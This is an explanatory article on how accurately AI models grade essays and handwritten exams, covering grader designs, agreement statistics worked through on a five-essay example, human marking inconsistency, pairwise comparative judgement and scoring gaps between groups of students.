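# How accurately AI grades open-ended student work

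## How AI grading works and how its accuracy is measured

AI grading means using a language model, a program that reads and writes text, to score work that students have written in their own words or by hand. The model, its instructions and the software around it together form an AI grader. Some models, called vision-language models, take images as well as text, so they can grade scanned pages. Universities, exam boards and researchers have tried AI graders on school essays, one-sentence science answers and long handwritten derivations. They nearly always judge the results by comparing the AI's scores with the scores that people gave the same work, which are called reference scores.

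Work is open-ended when the student composes the answer, as in an essay, a proof or a sketched graph, instead of picking it from a list. A multiple-choice test can be graded with a key because each question has few possible answers and each answer is either right or wrong. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) identifies two difficulties in grading short answers, which are that students can word the same correct idea very differently and that partly correct work needs partial credit. *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) observes that a physics student can reach a correct number through bad reasoning or a wrong one through a sound method, so the examiner has to follow all of the student's reasoning. Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but they cannot examine a proof or a drawing, and a student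 who slips in the last line of a long calculation loses all the marks, a complaint reported in *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026).

Software for scoring essays is much older than today's language models. Programs such as e-rater and IntelliMetric scored essays for the TOEFL, GRE and GMAT admission tests. Their developers took thousands of hand-marked scripts, had the program measure features such as vocabulary and grammatical errors, and weighted those features to predict the human mark. According to the short history in Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, these systems agreed with trained raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Critics showed, however, that some of them rewarded length and fancy vocabulary whatever the essay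 argued. Neural networks later learned their own features from the marked scripts, which improved the predictions but made the reasons for a score harder to inspect. A general language model needs no marked scripts. The instructor writes a rubric, the rules for what earns marks, in ordinary language, and the same model can grade a history essay and a thermodynamics derivation. This removes the most expensive step of the old method, but that step also tied the program's scale to the human one. Without it, a 60 from the model may not mean the same as a 60 from the department.

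### What the model receives and returns

A typical request to the model contains the question, the rubric, often a reference answer, and the student's work. It also includes instructions, such as to accept any mathematically equivalent method or not to deduct marks twice for the same early mistake. The model returns a score or a set of judgements, usually with reasons. Some systems also return feedback for the student and a flag for human review.

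In an example from Schaus and Ronval, a student has to solve the equation sin²(4x) + cos⁴(2x) = 1 for 8 points. The rubric has five conditions, each with its own marks: 2 points for applying the double-angle formula, 2 for the factorisation, 1.5 for solving one of the two resulting cases, 2 for solving the other, and 0.5 for stating the full solution set. The student works correctly as far as cos²(2x) = 1/3, then forgets the negative square root. The model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, returns "true" or "false" for each condition, along with a justification for the examiner and a paragraph of feedback. It returns "false" only for the condition with the missing root. Ordinary code then adds 2 + 2 + 1.5 + 0 + 0.5 to get 6, so the language model cannot make a mistake in the addition.

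An AI can score work by rubric item, judging whether it meets each condition and adding up the marks, or holistically, giving one overall mark. Holistic scoring is quicker to set up and suits work whose quality is hard to break into parts, which is the usual argument for using it on essays. However, an examiner cannot check how the model arrived at a single mark such as 62, and Schaus and Ronval warn that a model producing a whole exam mark in one go may make arithmetic slips and apply a shifting standard. With rubric items, an examiner can see which condition the AI thought was unmet and overrule that one decision. But the person writing the rubric has to anticipate what students will do, and no list of conditions covers everything. People also do not always use rubrics as intended. Schaus and Ronval cite research in which human graders formed an overall impression first and then ticked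 the items that would produce it.

Many rubrics fall between the two, with a few broad criteria and a small scale for each. Researchers therefore use "holistic" loosely, and it helps to check which rubric the graders were given.

### Two designs for handwriting

An AI grader can transcribe a handwritten page into typed text and formulas and grade the transcript, or it can grade the image directly. *What a difference two years make* (Kortemeyer, 2026) describes both designs on the same Swiss physics exam. In the 2024 version, a tool called Mathpix converted the handwriting into formula code, a vision model described the diagrams in words, and a text-only model scored the result. In the 2026 version, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra grades directly from the student's complete scanned exam, using a 25-page file of questions, solutions and marking rules.

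Transcription lets a teacher check the transcript against the page for misreadings, and the scoring model doesn't need to process images. But the scorer has only the transcript to work with. If the description of a diagram leaves out a line joining two points, scoring the same transcript again cannot recover it. Kortemeyer notes that ten repeated scorings can therefore agree closely because they all share the same reading error. Kortemeyer's team also found that showing the transcribing model the problem statement could bias it toward the expected solution. If the model silently corrects a student's mistake, which is called over-correction, the grader receives a better answer than the student wrote. Studies of two American university courses examine transcription failures in practice.

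Grading from the image preserves arrows, crossings-out and sketches in the margin. The model can still misread the work, but without a transcript, the examiner has to spot the error in the model's justification. Systems also differ in how much of the page they show the model. Schaus and Ronval crop the scan to the box for one question, which keeps the model's attention on the relevant work but loses anything the student continued elsewhere. Kortemeyer's 2026 system sends everything at once.

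### Measures of agreement, on one example

Suppose a lecturer and an AI grader each mark the same five essays out of 100. British universities turn such marks into degree classes, with a first starting at 70, an upper second at 60, a lower second at 50 and a third at 40.

| Student | Lecturer | AI | AI minus lecturer | Lecturer's class | AI's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | +15 | Third | Lower second |
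| B | 50 | 58 | +8 | Lower second | Lower second |
| C | 60 | 62 | +2 | Upper second | Upper second |
| D | 70 | 65 | −5 | First | Upper second |
| E | 80 | 68 | −12 | First | Upper second |

**Exact agreement** is the share of pieces on which the two scores are identical. Here it is 0 out of 5. On a 100-mark scale that means little, since two careful lecturers would rarely give the same mark either. In *Quantifying marker agreement*, a guide from the British exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, Bramley (2007) recommends reporting at least exact agreement for items worth up to three marks. For long scales, he suggests counting the scores that fall within a few marks of each other. The AI's score is within five marks of the lecturer's on two of the five essays.

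**Mean difference** is the average of AI score minus reference score. The five gaps sum to 8, so the mean difference is 8/5 = +1.6, which makes the AI look very slightly generous. That describes almost none of the students in the table, because the AI scored A far too high and E far too low, and those errors cancel out in the average.

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their direction: (15 + 8 + 2 + 5 + 12)/5 = 8.4 marks. It is the easiest of these figures to explain to a student. To interpret it, a reader also needs the length of the scale, because an error of 8.4 marks is far more serious out of 20 than out of 100.

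**Correlation** (r) measures how closely the pairs of scores lie along a straight line. Call the lecturer's marks h and the AI's marks a. The lecturer's mean is 60 and the AI's is 61.6. The variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 200 for the lecturer and 21.84 for the AI. The covariance, the average product of the two distances from the means, is 66. Then

$$r = \frac{s_{ha}}{s_h s_a} = \frac{66}{\sqrt{200 \times 21.84}} \approx 0.999.$$

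This correlation is nearly perfect, even though the grader gave lower than first-class marks to both students who had earned them. Correlation does not change when one grader adds ten marks to everyone or scales everyone's marks into a narrow band. Bramley gives a milder, hypothetical example of a 20-mark essay question on which the marker's and principal examiner's marks correlate at 0.90 but differ by three or more on several scripts.

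**R²** is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line fit on the other explains. With a single predictor it is just r squared, here about 0.997, and it has the same weakness. Kortemeyer's illustration is a system that always awards half the human mark: its R² is exactly 1. He therefore reports the fitted line as well. In the example the line is

$$a = 41.8 + 0.33\,h,$$

so ten extra marks from the lecturer become 3.3 extra marks from the AI. A slope well under 1 signals score compression, in which weak work is over-marked and strong work under-marked, and studies of undergraduate essays at British universities have found it in real marks.

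**Concordance correlation** was designed to penalise these things. It compares the points with the line on which both scores are equal, where ordinary correlation accepts any straight line that slopes upward:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{ha}}{s_h^2 + s_a^2 + (\bar h - \bar a)^2} = \frac{2 \times 66}{200 + 21.84 + 2.56} = \frac{132}{224.4} \approx 0.59.$$

The last term in the denominator grows as the difference between the two means increases. If the means and variances match, the formula reduces to r. In the example, the difference in means adds only 2.56 to the denominator, so the drop from 0.999 to 0.59 comes almost entirely from the difference between the variances, which are 200 and 21.84.

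**Kappa** applies to categories such as degree classes, and it asks how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of exact matches and p_e the share expected from how often each grader uses each category, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Only B and C keep their class, so p_o is 0.4. The expected share is 0.2, and kappa is 0.25. This plain version treats a near miss and a wild one alike. **Quadratic weighted kappa**, the form common in research on essay scoring, charges each disagreement by the square of its distance:

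$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}.$$

O_ij is the number of pieces that the human puts in category i and the AI in category j, E_ij is the number expected by chance, and k is the number of categories. With the four classes numbered 1 to 4, the human and the AI differ by one class on three students, so the squared distances add up to 3, compared with 8.2 expected by chance. The constant (k − 1)² cancels, and κ_w = 1 − 3/8.2 ≈ 0.63.

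So the same five students yield a kappa of 0.25 or 0.63, depending on a choice often reported in a footnote. Weighted kappa on the raw marks is again 0.59, because there the formula is algebraically the same as the concordance correlation. Bramley would avoid kappa in exam marking altogether, because its size depends on how the marks are spread over the categories and because people running exams want to know how far markers fall short of perfection, not whether they do better than chance.

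**Intraclass correlation** handles any number of graders. It splits the variation in scores into real differences between the pieces of work, differences in how harsh the graders are, and a remainder, then reports the first part as a share of the total. In the version that counts differences in harshness as error, the coefficient for the lecturer and the AI is 0.64. That is the reliability of a single grader's mark. The reliability of the two graders' average mark is 0.78 for the same data, because averaging cancels some of the error. Other versions ignore differences in harshness. A published intraclass correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which version it is, and Bramley thinks a statistician should choose. The coefficient also depends on the students. If they are all about equally good, their work differs little, so the coefficient falls even when the graders are just as careful.

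Which of these matters depends on what the marks are for. If the department is giving a prize to the two best essayists, the AI in the table picks the right two. If the marks decide degree classes, it puts three out of five students in the wrong class. Because Pathak and colleagues study the selection of a Physics Olympiad team, they report rank correlation and the overlap between the two top groups as well as average gaps.

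A correlation of 0.999 is still useful, because a grader's marks can be rescaled if it ranks students correctly but compresses the range. Inverting the fitted line converts the AI's 55, 58, 62, 65 and 68 to roughly 40, 49, 61, 70 and 79. This corrects nearly all of the error, although B now misses a lower second by one mark and gets a third. Fitting the line requires a batch of human marks, and a new batch whenever the question or the model changes.

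### Human graders disagree too

All these measures take the human score as the standard, but human graders also disagree with each other. In a classic 1913 study, the American researchers Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott had many high-school teachers mark the same geometry paper. *The Present Status of Written Examinations and Suggestions for Their Improvement* (Monroe and Souders, 1923) reports that 116 teachers gave marks ranging from 28 to 92 out of 100. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) lists 138 teachers and a probable error of 7.5, meaning that about half the marks fell within 7.5 points of the centre. The probable error is a better guide to ordinary disagreement, because the range depends only on the highest and lowest marks. Starch and Elliott had expected marks to vary less in mathematics than in the English papers they had studied a year earlier,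 but they varied more. According to Meadows and Billington, one explanation Starch and Elliott offered was that some teachers took marks off for untidy work while others ignored it.

Those teachers had no common marking scheme, and graders who share one mark more consistently. In 1921 the College Entrance Examination Board had 413 algebra papers and 396 geometry papers each marked twice by independent readers, who shared instructions and had spent several days working side by side under supervisors. *On the Reliability of Examination Markings*, a 1922 letter in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, reported that the two sets of marks correlated at 0.986 for algebra and 0.956 for geometry. The letter concluded that the first reading was entirely reliable, which a correlation cannot establish, as the five essays show. Even so, these marks were far more consistent than those of the earlier teachers,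 which ranged from 28 to 92.

The same grader can also be inconsistent. Brookhart and colleagues describe a 1925 study in which 30 English teachers marked five compositions, then marked them again two months later. One composition in five changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. Schaus and Ronval summarise later research, which found that an average script gets a better mark when it follows weak ones, that graders' severity drifts over a long session, and that messy handwriting lowers the mark for content even when graders are told to ignore it.

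Tang, Ambrose and Cheng provide the most useful recent figures because they measured human graders and an AI on the same handwritten physics solutions. Four instructors at the University of Notre Dame graded students' solutions to a three-part problem about a stone thrown from a roof. They graded the first ten solutions with a "holistic" rubric, which rated six skills from 0 to 3 based on the whole answer, and another ten with a checklist that tied points to specific steps in specific parts. Agreement among the four instructors, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.88 with the holistic rubric and 0.94 with the checklist. For partly correct answers, it was 0.28 with the holistic rubric and 0.89 with the checklist.

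The direction is plausible, but the 0.28 deserves some caution because it rests on three answers and the instructors never applied the two rubrics to the same student's work. The checklist round happened to include three solutions to which every instructor gave full marks. Part of the drop comes from the sampling effect described above. The three middling answers averaged 11.5, 13.5 and 14.25 out of 18, so there was little difference between them to detect. The instructors did disagree, with marks from 9 to 14 on one answer and from 11 to 16 on another, and one instructor was the harshest on all three. But their spread on these answers was only moderately wider than on the rest.

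Tang and colleagues describe their coefficient as the reliability of the raters' average. Calculated from the individual marks they print for the first round, the reliability of a single instructor is 0.88 and 0.28, while that of the average of four is 0.97 and 0.61. The published figures are therefore best read as single-grader reliability, which suggests the instructors were more reliable than the description implies.

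The AI in this study was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that read the scans directly. Adding it as a fifth rater in the first round moved the coefficient from 0.88 to 0.89, and for the middling answers from 0.28 to 0.30, so it seemed to grade roughly like a fifth instructor. In the checklist round, with the rubric alone, the coefficient including the AI was 0.90 to 0.92, against 0.94 for the humans. When the researchers added one worked example to the prompt, a student answer with full marks, the coefficient for middling answers fell to between −0.09 and 0.14. On one solution that the instructors had marked at 14.5 out of 20 on average, GPT-4o's average was between 3 and 6. The overall coefficient for all ten answers still stayed between 0.78 and 0.92. Four humans who agree with each other keep the overall coefficient high, so it is a poor measure of how well the fifth rater agrees with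 them.

Researchers deal with imperfect reference scores in different ways. In Pathak and colleagues' Olympiad data, a second examiner checked every mark before release, and students could challenge the result. Kortemeyer uses the marks that teaching assistants recorded at the time and did not have work regraded to settle who was right when the AI differed. A one-mark gap between the AI and the reference is more likely to be the AI's mistake in the first kind of study than in the second.

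## School essays scored one at a time and compared in pairs

In a study that The Hechinger Report described in 2024, Tamara Tate of the University of California, Irvine, and her colleagues had ChatGPT score about 1,800 history and English essays by middle and high school students. Trained people had already scored the essays. ChatGPT's average matched the human average, but its scores for individual students were less accurate. It gave exactly the human score on about 40% of essays, while two human raters match about half the time, and it mostly gave scores between 2 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. It came within one point of the human score on 89% of essays in one batch, 83% in another and 76% in a batch of history essays. Coming within one point is a lenient test on a six-point scale, because a program that gave every essay a 3 would pass on every essay that a human had marked 2, 3 or 4.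 Tate thought ChatGPT was good enough to give a provisional grade on a first draft, but not to give grades that count.

Even the averages no longer matched with a newer model. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, which runs the TOEFL, reported in a letter published below the article that they had run GPT-4o on over 12,000 essays from the same dataset. Its scores averaged 0.9 points lower than the human ones and matched them exactly only 30% of the time.

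### GPT and Llama models without training on marked essays

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, tested off-the-shelf models, as a teacher would use them, on three sets of essays. Two sets come from ASAP, a public collection of essays by pupils in grades 7 to 10, each marked by two people. One has 1,783 essays with a single overall mark from 1 to 6, and the other has 1,569 shorter essays with marks for ideas, organisation, style and conventions that add up to a total out of 12. The third set, DREsS, has 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English, with one rater's marks on a scale from 3 to 15. Each model returned a score with a short explanation.

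The table gives the quadratic weighted kappa between each model and a human rater.

| Grader | ASAP, 1 to 6 | ASAP, 0 to 12 | DREsS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.72 | 0.72 | – |
| Llama 2 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Llama 4 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Newer models were not consistently better than older ones. However, the table does not cover the best models of late 2026, since GPT-5 mini is a small model from the generation before GPT-6 Astra. On the first ASAP set, GPT-5 mini's average error was 24% of the scale, or 1.2 marks, compared with about 0.35 marks between the two human graders.

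Some of the disagreement arises because Llama 3 and the human raters use the scale differently. Their scores on that set correlate at 0.57, but kappa is only 0.30, so rescaling Llama 3's scores, as in the example of the five essays, would reduce the disagreement. Rescaling cannot raise R², however, which is only about a third.

Mathew and colleagues also found score compression, with the gap between model and human scores changing roughly linearly from the weakest essays to the strongest. Part of this pattern would appear with any two raters who agree imperfectly, including ASAP's own human raters. When essays are sorted by one rater's marks, the second rater will look generous at the bottom and harsh at the top, because the first rater misjudged some of the essays with extreme marks. The score distributions are better evidence of compression. On the second ASAP set, most models' marks clustered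 around the middle of the scale, but GPT-3.5 marked nearly everything low.

The researchers then read the essays on which the models and the human raters differed most. The low-scoring ones were short and readable but gave little support for their claims. Humans gave these very low marks, and the models gave somewhat higher ones, often commenting that the essay addressed the question. The high-scoring ones were long and well developed, with small mistakes. A grammar checker flagged at least one error, most often in spelling, in every essay that humans gave full marks. The humans had not taken marks off for these errors, but the models did and mentioned them in their feedback. Mathew and colleagues suspect that people forgive small errors when the argument is good, but they note that existing datasets cannot test this.

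Telling the model the pupil's grade level or showing it two marked essays slightly raised its agreement with the human raters in some cases but not in others. Successive models from the same company often agreed with each other more closely than with the human raters, so a school that checks one GPT model's marks with another would probably miss the errors they share.

The models' scores were consistent with their own feedback. Mathew and colleagues used a separate program to count praise and criticism of each trait, and found that low scores came with criticism and high scores with praise. The link was clear for content and organisation and weaker for word choice and sentence fluency. On the second ASAP set, the best predictor of GPT-4.1's scores was praise for ideas, while for GPT-3.5 it was criticism of spelling, grammar and style. Mathew and colleagues see this consistency as a reason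 to use the models to support teachers. But it is weak evidence that the scores are right, because the models were told to justify their scores and can justify a wrong one just as fluently.

### Ten criteria for German stories

*Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared models with teachers on separate criteria. Pupils in years 7 and 8 at two German schools wrote the 20 stories, which were based on Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" or on paintings by Edward Hopper. Thirty-seven teachers rated the stories from 1 to 6 on nine criteria and an overall judgement, with three to seven teachers per story. Five models rated each story ten times, and the researchers averaged the ten runs.

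The results below are for GPT-4o and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The correlations are rank correlations with the teachers' average.

| Criterion | GPT-4o, correlation | o1, correlation | Teachers' mean | o1's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 0.85 | 0.81 | 3.43 | 2.91 |
| Direct speech and inner monologue | 0.52 | 0.81 | 3.71 | 4.42 |
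| Verbal images | 0.68 | 0.74 | 3.99 | 4.78 |
| Conclusion | 0.45 | 0.71 | 3.76 | 4.54 |
| Headline | 0.16 | 0.70 | 3.61 | 4.96 |
| Expression and sentence structure | 0.63 | 0.68 | 3.74 | 4.11 |
| Plot logic | 0.59 | 0.61 | 3.93 | 5.19 |
| Main part | 0.39 | 0.47 | 3.77 | 4.78 |
| Introduction | 0.33 | 0.13 | 3.85 | 4.87 |
| Overall | 0.58 | 0.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |

*AI as Essay Grader* (2025), a summary from the lead researcher's university, the Technical University of Munich (TUM), concludes that AI is helpful with language and risky with content. The results in the table are a bit more mixed, because o1 ranked the stories much as the teachers did on the headline and the conclusion, which both count as content. It was weaker on the introduction and the main part, where a reader has to judge whether suspense builds. On plot logic it ranked the stories moderately well but gave them an average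 of 5.19 out of 6, more than a point above the teachers' average. Spelling was the only criterion on which it was stricter than the teachers.

Spelling also counted for more in the models' overall judgement. The overall rating correlated with the spelling rating at 0.61 for teachers and at 0.89 for both GPT-4o and o1. The teachers' overall rating correlated most strongly with plot logic and the main part. GPT-3.5 hardly distinguished between the criteria, and its overall rating correlated at 0.86 or more with every one of them. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression colours each separate mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists it among the well-documented faults of human essay markers. Seßler and colleagues suggest that it occurs in the models because they write their ratings one after another, so each new number depends partly on those before it. Asking for each criterion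 in a separate request would remove that dependence.

The two open models, Llama 3 and Mixtral, marked the stories almost at random. Their intraclass correlation across ten runs on the same stories was about zero, and averaging the runs gave every story a score near the middle.

With only 20 stories, a correlation of 0.74 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.9, so the table cannot support a detailed ranking of the criteria. The contrast between spelling and the main part is more believable because it appears with both models and fits what Mathew and colleagues found by reading essays.

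### How comparative judgement builds a scale

Many of the problems so far concern the scale, meaning what deserves a 4 and how far apart the scores of a good essay and a weak one should be. Comparative judgement avoids these questions by having a judge pick the better of two essays. A statistical model then turns many such choices into a score for each essay. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the idea to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his law of comparative judgement in 1927, and notes its later use on student work.

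The common method today is the Bradley–Terry model. Every essay i has an unknown quality θ_i, and the chance that a judge prefers essay i to essay j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}.$$

If two essays are equally good, each has a one-half chance of winning. If they differ by one unit, the better one wins about 73% of the time. The Rasch model, which test designers use for exam questions, has the same form but compares a pupil's ability with a question's difficulty. The software estimates each essay's quality, θ, by searching for the values that make the judges' actual choices most probable.

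Suppose judges compare essays A and B twelve times and choose A nine times. They compare B and C three times and choose B twice, and nobody compares A with C. The odds of A over B are 9 to 3, so the difference in their scores, θ_A − θ_B, is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The odds of B over C are 2 to 1, so θ_B − θ_C = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.69 and A's is 1.79, and the model predicts that A would beat C six times out of seven. Win rates are a worse measure. B won five of its fifteen comparisons and C won one of its three, so both have a win rate of one third, although judges preferred B to C. B's rate is low because most of its comparisons were against A, the strongest essay. With more essays, some choices will contradict each other, and the software has to find the scores that best fit all of them.

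When essays are compared in pairs, only the differences between the resulting scores have meaning. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) points out, for research papers, that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To turn the scores into grades, someone has to include essays whose grades are already known or decide where the grade boundaries fall.

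The method also needs a lot of judgements. A class of 30 essays has 435 possible pairs, and 12,000 essays have about 72 million, so in practice judges compare only a sample. *Comparative Judgement*, a guide from the English exam board AQA, cites a review in which the reliability of human comparative judgement ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually reach with a mark scheme. This comparison slightly favours the method because many judges see each script, and averaging over several people would make ordinary marking more reliable too.

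### AI models as judges

A language model can make these choices in bulk. No More Marking, a British organisation that has run comparative judgement for schools for about ten years, now also sells AI judging. According to its *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, its staff first gave models an essay and a rubric. They found the results underwhelming, with some large errors they could not explain, and switched to having models compare pairs of essays.

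In April 2026, Christodoulou and Wheadon, the organisation's director of education and chief executive, reviewed its first year with AI judges in *The black box of AI assessment*. They report that the AI picks the same essay as a human judge 82% to 83% of the time in creative writing, and that two humans agree about 85% of the time. AI judges agree with each other more than humans do. When the organisation split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results correlated about as strongly from one session to the next in both groups. AI scores for Australian pupils in years 2 to 6 also followed the expected curve, with progress fast at first and slower later.

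The gap of two or three percentage points between AI-human and human-human agreement is impressively small if it holds up. Two judges choosing at random would agree half the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.65 for an AI and a human and 0.70 for two humans. Agreement also depends on which pairs the judges see, since anyone can tell a strong essay from a very weak one. The higher agreement among AI judges is less informative, because copies of one model share the same preferences. Christodoulou and Wheadon note that an AI that measured only length would give highly reproducible results.

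No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that in nearly 200,000 pieces of writing, all the really big disagreements between AI and human judges came from human error, such as a judge pressing the wrong button or reacting to bad handwriting. The organisation decided which side had erred. It acknowledges that the AI made some smaller mistakes and that unusual responses still cause problems. Christodoulou could not think of a way to trick the AI judges into giving an undeserved top mark, but the organisation has yet to make the systematic attempt it plans. It recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and people the rest, which means that human judges see every piece twice.

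Outside that organisation, Shibata and Miyamura (2025), two researchers at Deloitte in Japan, tested pairwise AI judging on public data in *LCES*. They used a tenth of the ASAP essays and 1,100 essays from TOEFL11, a collection written by people taking the TOEFL. A model judged 5,000 random pairs from each set, seeing each pair twice with the order reversed, and contradictory answers counted as ties. With GPT-4o, pairwise judging reached an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.65 on ASAP, against 0.51 when the same model scored essays directly. On TOEFL11 it reached 0.65 against 0.24. Across five models, pairwise judging beat direct scoring every time and lost only once to a more elaborate method that scores several traits and combines them. A system trained on marked essays from the same question did better still, reaching 0.79 on ASAP.

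Shibata and Miyamura stretched the pairwise scores so that the weakest essay got the lowest possible mark and the strongest got the highest, which automatically undoes score compression. They didn't stretch the direct scores, so part of the improvement may come from the stretching and not from better judgement. Stretching also works only if the batch contains both very weak and very strong essays, because the weakest essay gets the lowest mark even in a class where everybody wrote well. They also used RankNet, a small neural network that learns from the text of the essays as well as from the comparison results. It beat the plain Bradley–Terry model at every number of comparisons they tried, from 50 to 10,000, so the headline figures overstate what comparisons alone would achieve.

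The order of the essays mattered too. When the researchers swapped the two essays, GPT-4o changed its answer on 10% of ASAP pairs and 17% of TOEFL11 pairs. Mistral-7B, a small model, changed its answer on 43% and 51%. Treating these contradictory answers as ties made little difference to the final kappa, partly because errors in single comparisons average out over thousands of comparisons.

AI judges may differ a lot in quality, yet the usual ways of combining their judgments give each judge the same weight. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the Bradley–Terry model that estimates each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone, without any human marks. It beat simple averaging on benchmarks of machine-written text. That gain may not carry over to children's stories, but a school using two or three models could apply the same method.

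### Differences between groups of pupils

An AI grader can agree well with human raters overall and still score some groups more harshly. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) measures this in the most detail, using all 12,100 essays in TOEFL11, 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. Gayed graded them with Google's open model Gemma 3, adapted using 480 marked essays on two other questions. The public data include only a low, medium or high band for each essay, so Gayed compared the model's finer scores, on a scale up to 5, among essays that human raters had put in the same band.

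Native speakers of German, French, Italian or Spanish scored higher than native speakers of Japanese, Korean or Chinese, by 0.21 points in the low band, 0.33 in the medium and 0.30 in the high. Among essays that humans had rated high, the model rated 48% of those by Japanese speakers as medium, compared with 14% of those by German speakers. Among essays that humans had rated low, it rated 51% of those by the European group as medium, compared with 34% of those by the East Asian group.

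An unbalanced training set does not explain these offsets, because Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of the 480 training essays, yet their offsets had opposite signs. Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may react to features of a first language that the rubric does not count. Or the bands may be too coarse, so that German speakers in the high band wrote better essays than Japanese speakers in the same band and the model was right to score them higher. The second explanation has some support, since human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers'.

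A rough calculation from Gayed's band counts, assuming that each group's true scores follow a bell curve, suggests that the coarse bands alone would produce a gap between the European and East Asian groups of about 0.02 points in the low band, 0.1 in the medium and up to 0.2 in the high. That would explain much of the gap in the high band but little of it in the other two. Random error in the human marks would add somewhat more, because an essay in a low band is more likely to be there by mistake if it comes from a stronger group. Some real bias probably remains, but it is smaller than 0.3 points.

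In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o can infer a writer's demographics from an essay and whether this is associated with its scoring errors. They used about 5,600 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. When GPT-4o guessed whether the writer was a native English speaker, it was right 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic. It scored the essays in a separate session, and on some topics its error for non-native writers was larger when it had identified them correctly. Recognising the writer may not have caused the larger error, since essays with the clearest signs of a second language may be harder to score. Only about 560 of the essays came from non-native writers, and two thirds of those were on one topic.

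Evidence on ethnicity is patchier. In their letter, Johnson and Zhang of ETS reported that GPT-4o scored essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students significantly lower than human raters did, but they did not say how large the gap was. They also found that GPT-4o predicted a writer's ethnicity more accurately than it scored the essay. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) describes a demonstration in which ChatGPT gave the same third-grade essay a higher score when the instructions called the pupil White than when they called the pupil Black. The demonstration shows that a label can change a score, but one essay can't establish how often or by how much. The same work cites research showing that language models respond differently to African-American English. This research did not measure grading bias, but it is a reason to test AI graders on the dialect.

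Other studies found little or no evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work on GPT-4 in which scoring bias did not vary significantly with gender or first language. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) found that AI scores for written science answers were generally not biased against pupils still learning English. It recommends checking each proficiency level separately, since grouping all learners together could hide a gap at the lowest level. Science answers may also leave less room for bias than essays, because their rubrics award points for particular ideas and not for good prose.

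The remedies for score compression do not remove score gaps between groups. A fitted line adjusts every essay with the same AI score by the same amount, whoever wrote it. Pairwise judging doesn't remove the gaps either, because a model that prefers one group's style will prefer it in every comparison. Shibata and Miyamura correct only for the order in which the two essays are presented, and they recommend auditing for other biases before using their method where the marks matter.

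## Undergraduate essays at British universities

Essays make up much of a British psychology degree, and their marks help decide whether a student leaves with a first or a lower second. The OpRaise project, led by the Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi, tested how well AI graders reproduce those marks. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* reported the results in May 2026, and *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data more fully in October.

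The study used 761 essays that 125 students volunteered: 133 from Cambridge, 172 from Nottingham and 456 from Manchester Metropolitan. Staff had marked them in real assessments between 2022 and 2025, and the reference score is the final moderated mark out of 100. In March 2026 the researchers had three models mark every essay: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The first two were their companies' latest models. Gemini 3 Flash is a smaller model, chosen because requests to the larger Gemini versions were limited. All three are older than GPT-6 Astra, which graded the Swiss physics exam.

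### What the models were told

The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, covering every combination of three choices:

- **Criteria:** no rubric, a short list of grade boundaries, or the university's full rubric.
- **Information about the scale:** none, the usual distribution of marks, or that distribution plus a warning not to bunch marks in the middle.
- **Method:** give a mark directly, judge criterion by criterion, or pick a degree class first and then a mark within it.

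In the simplest prompt, the team told the model only that it was an experienced examiner at the named university. No prompt included a marked essay. The team used 153 essays to choose the best prompt for each model, then tested that prompt on the other 608.

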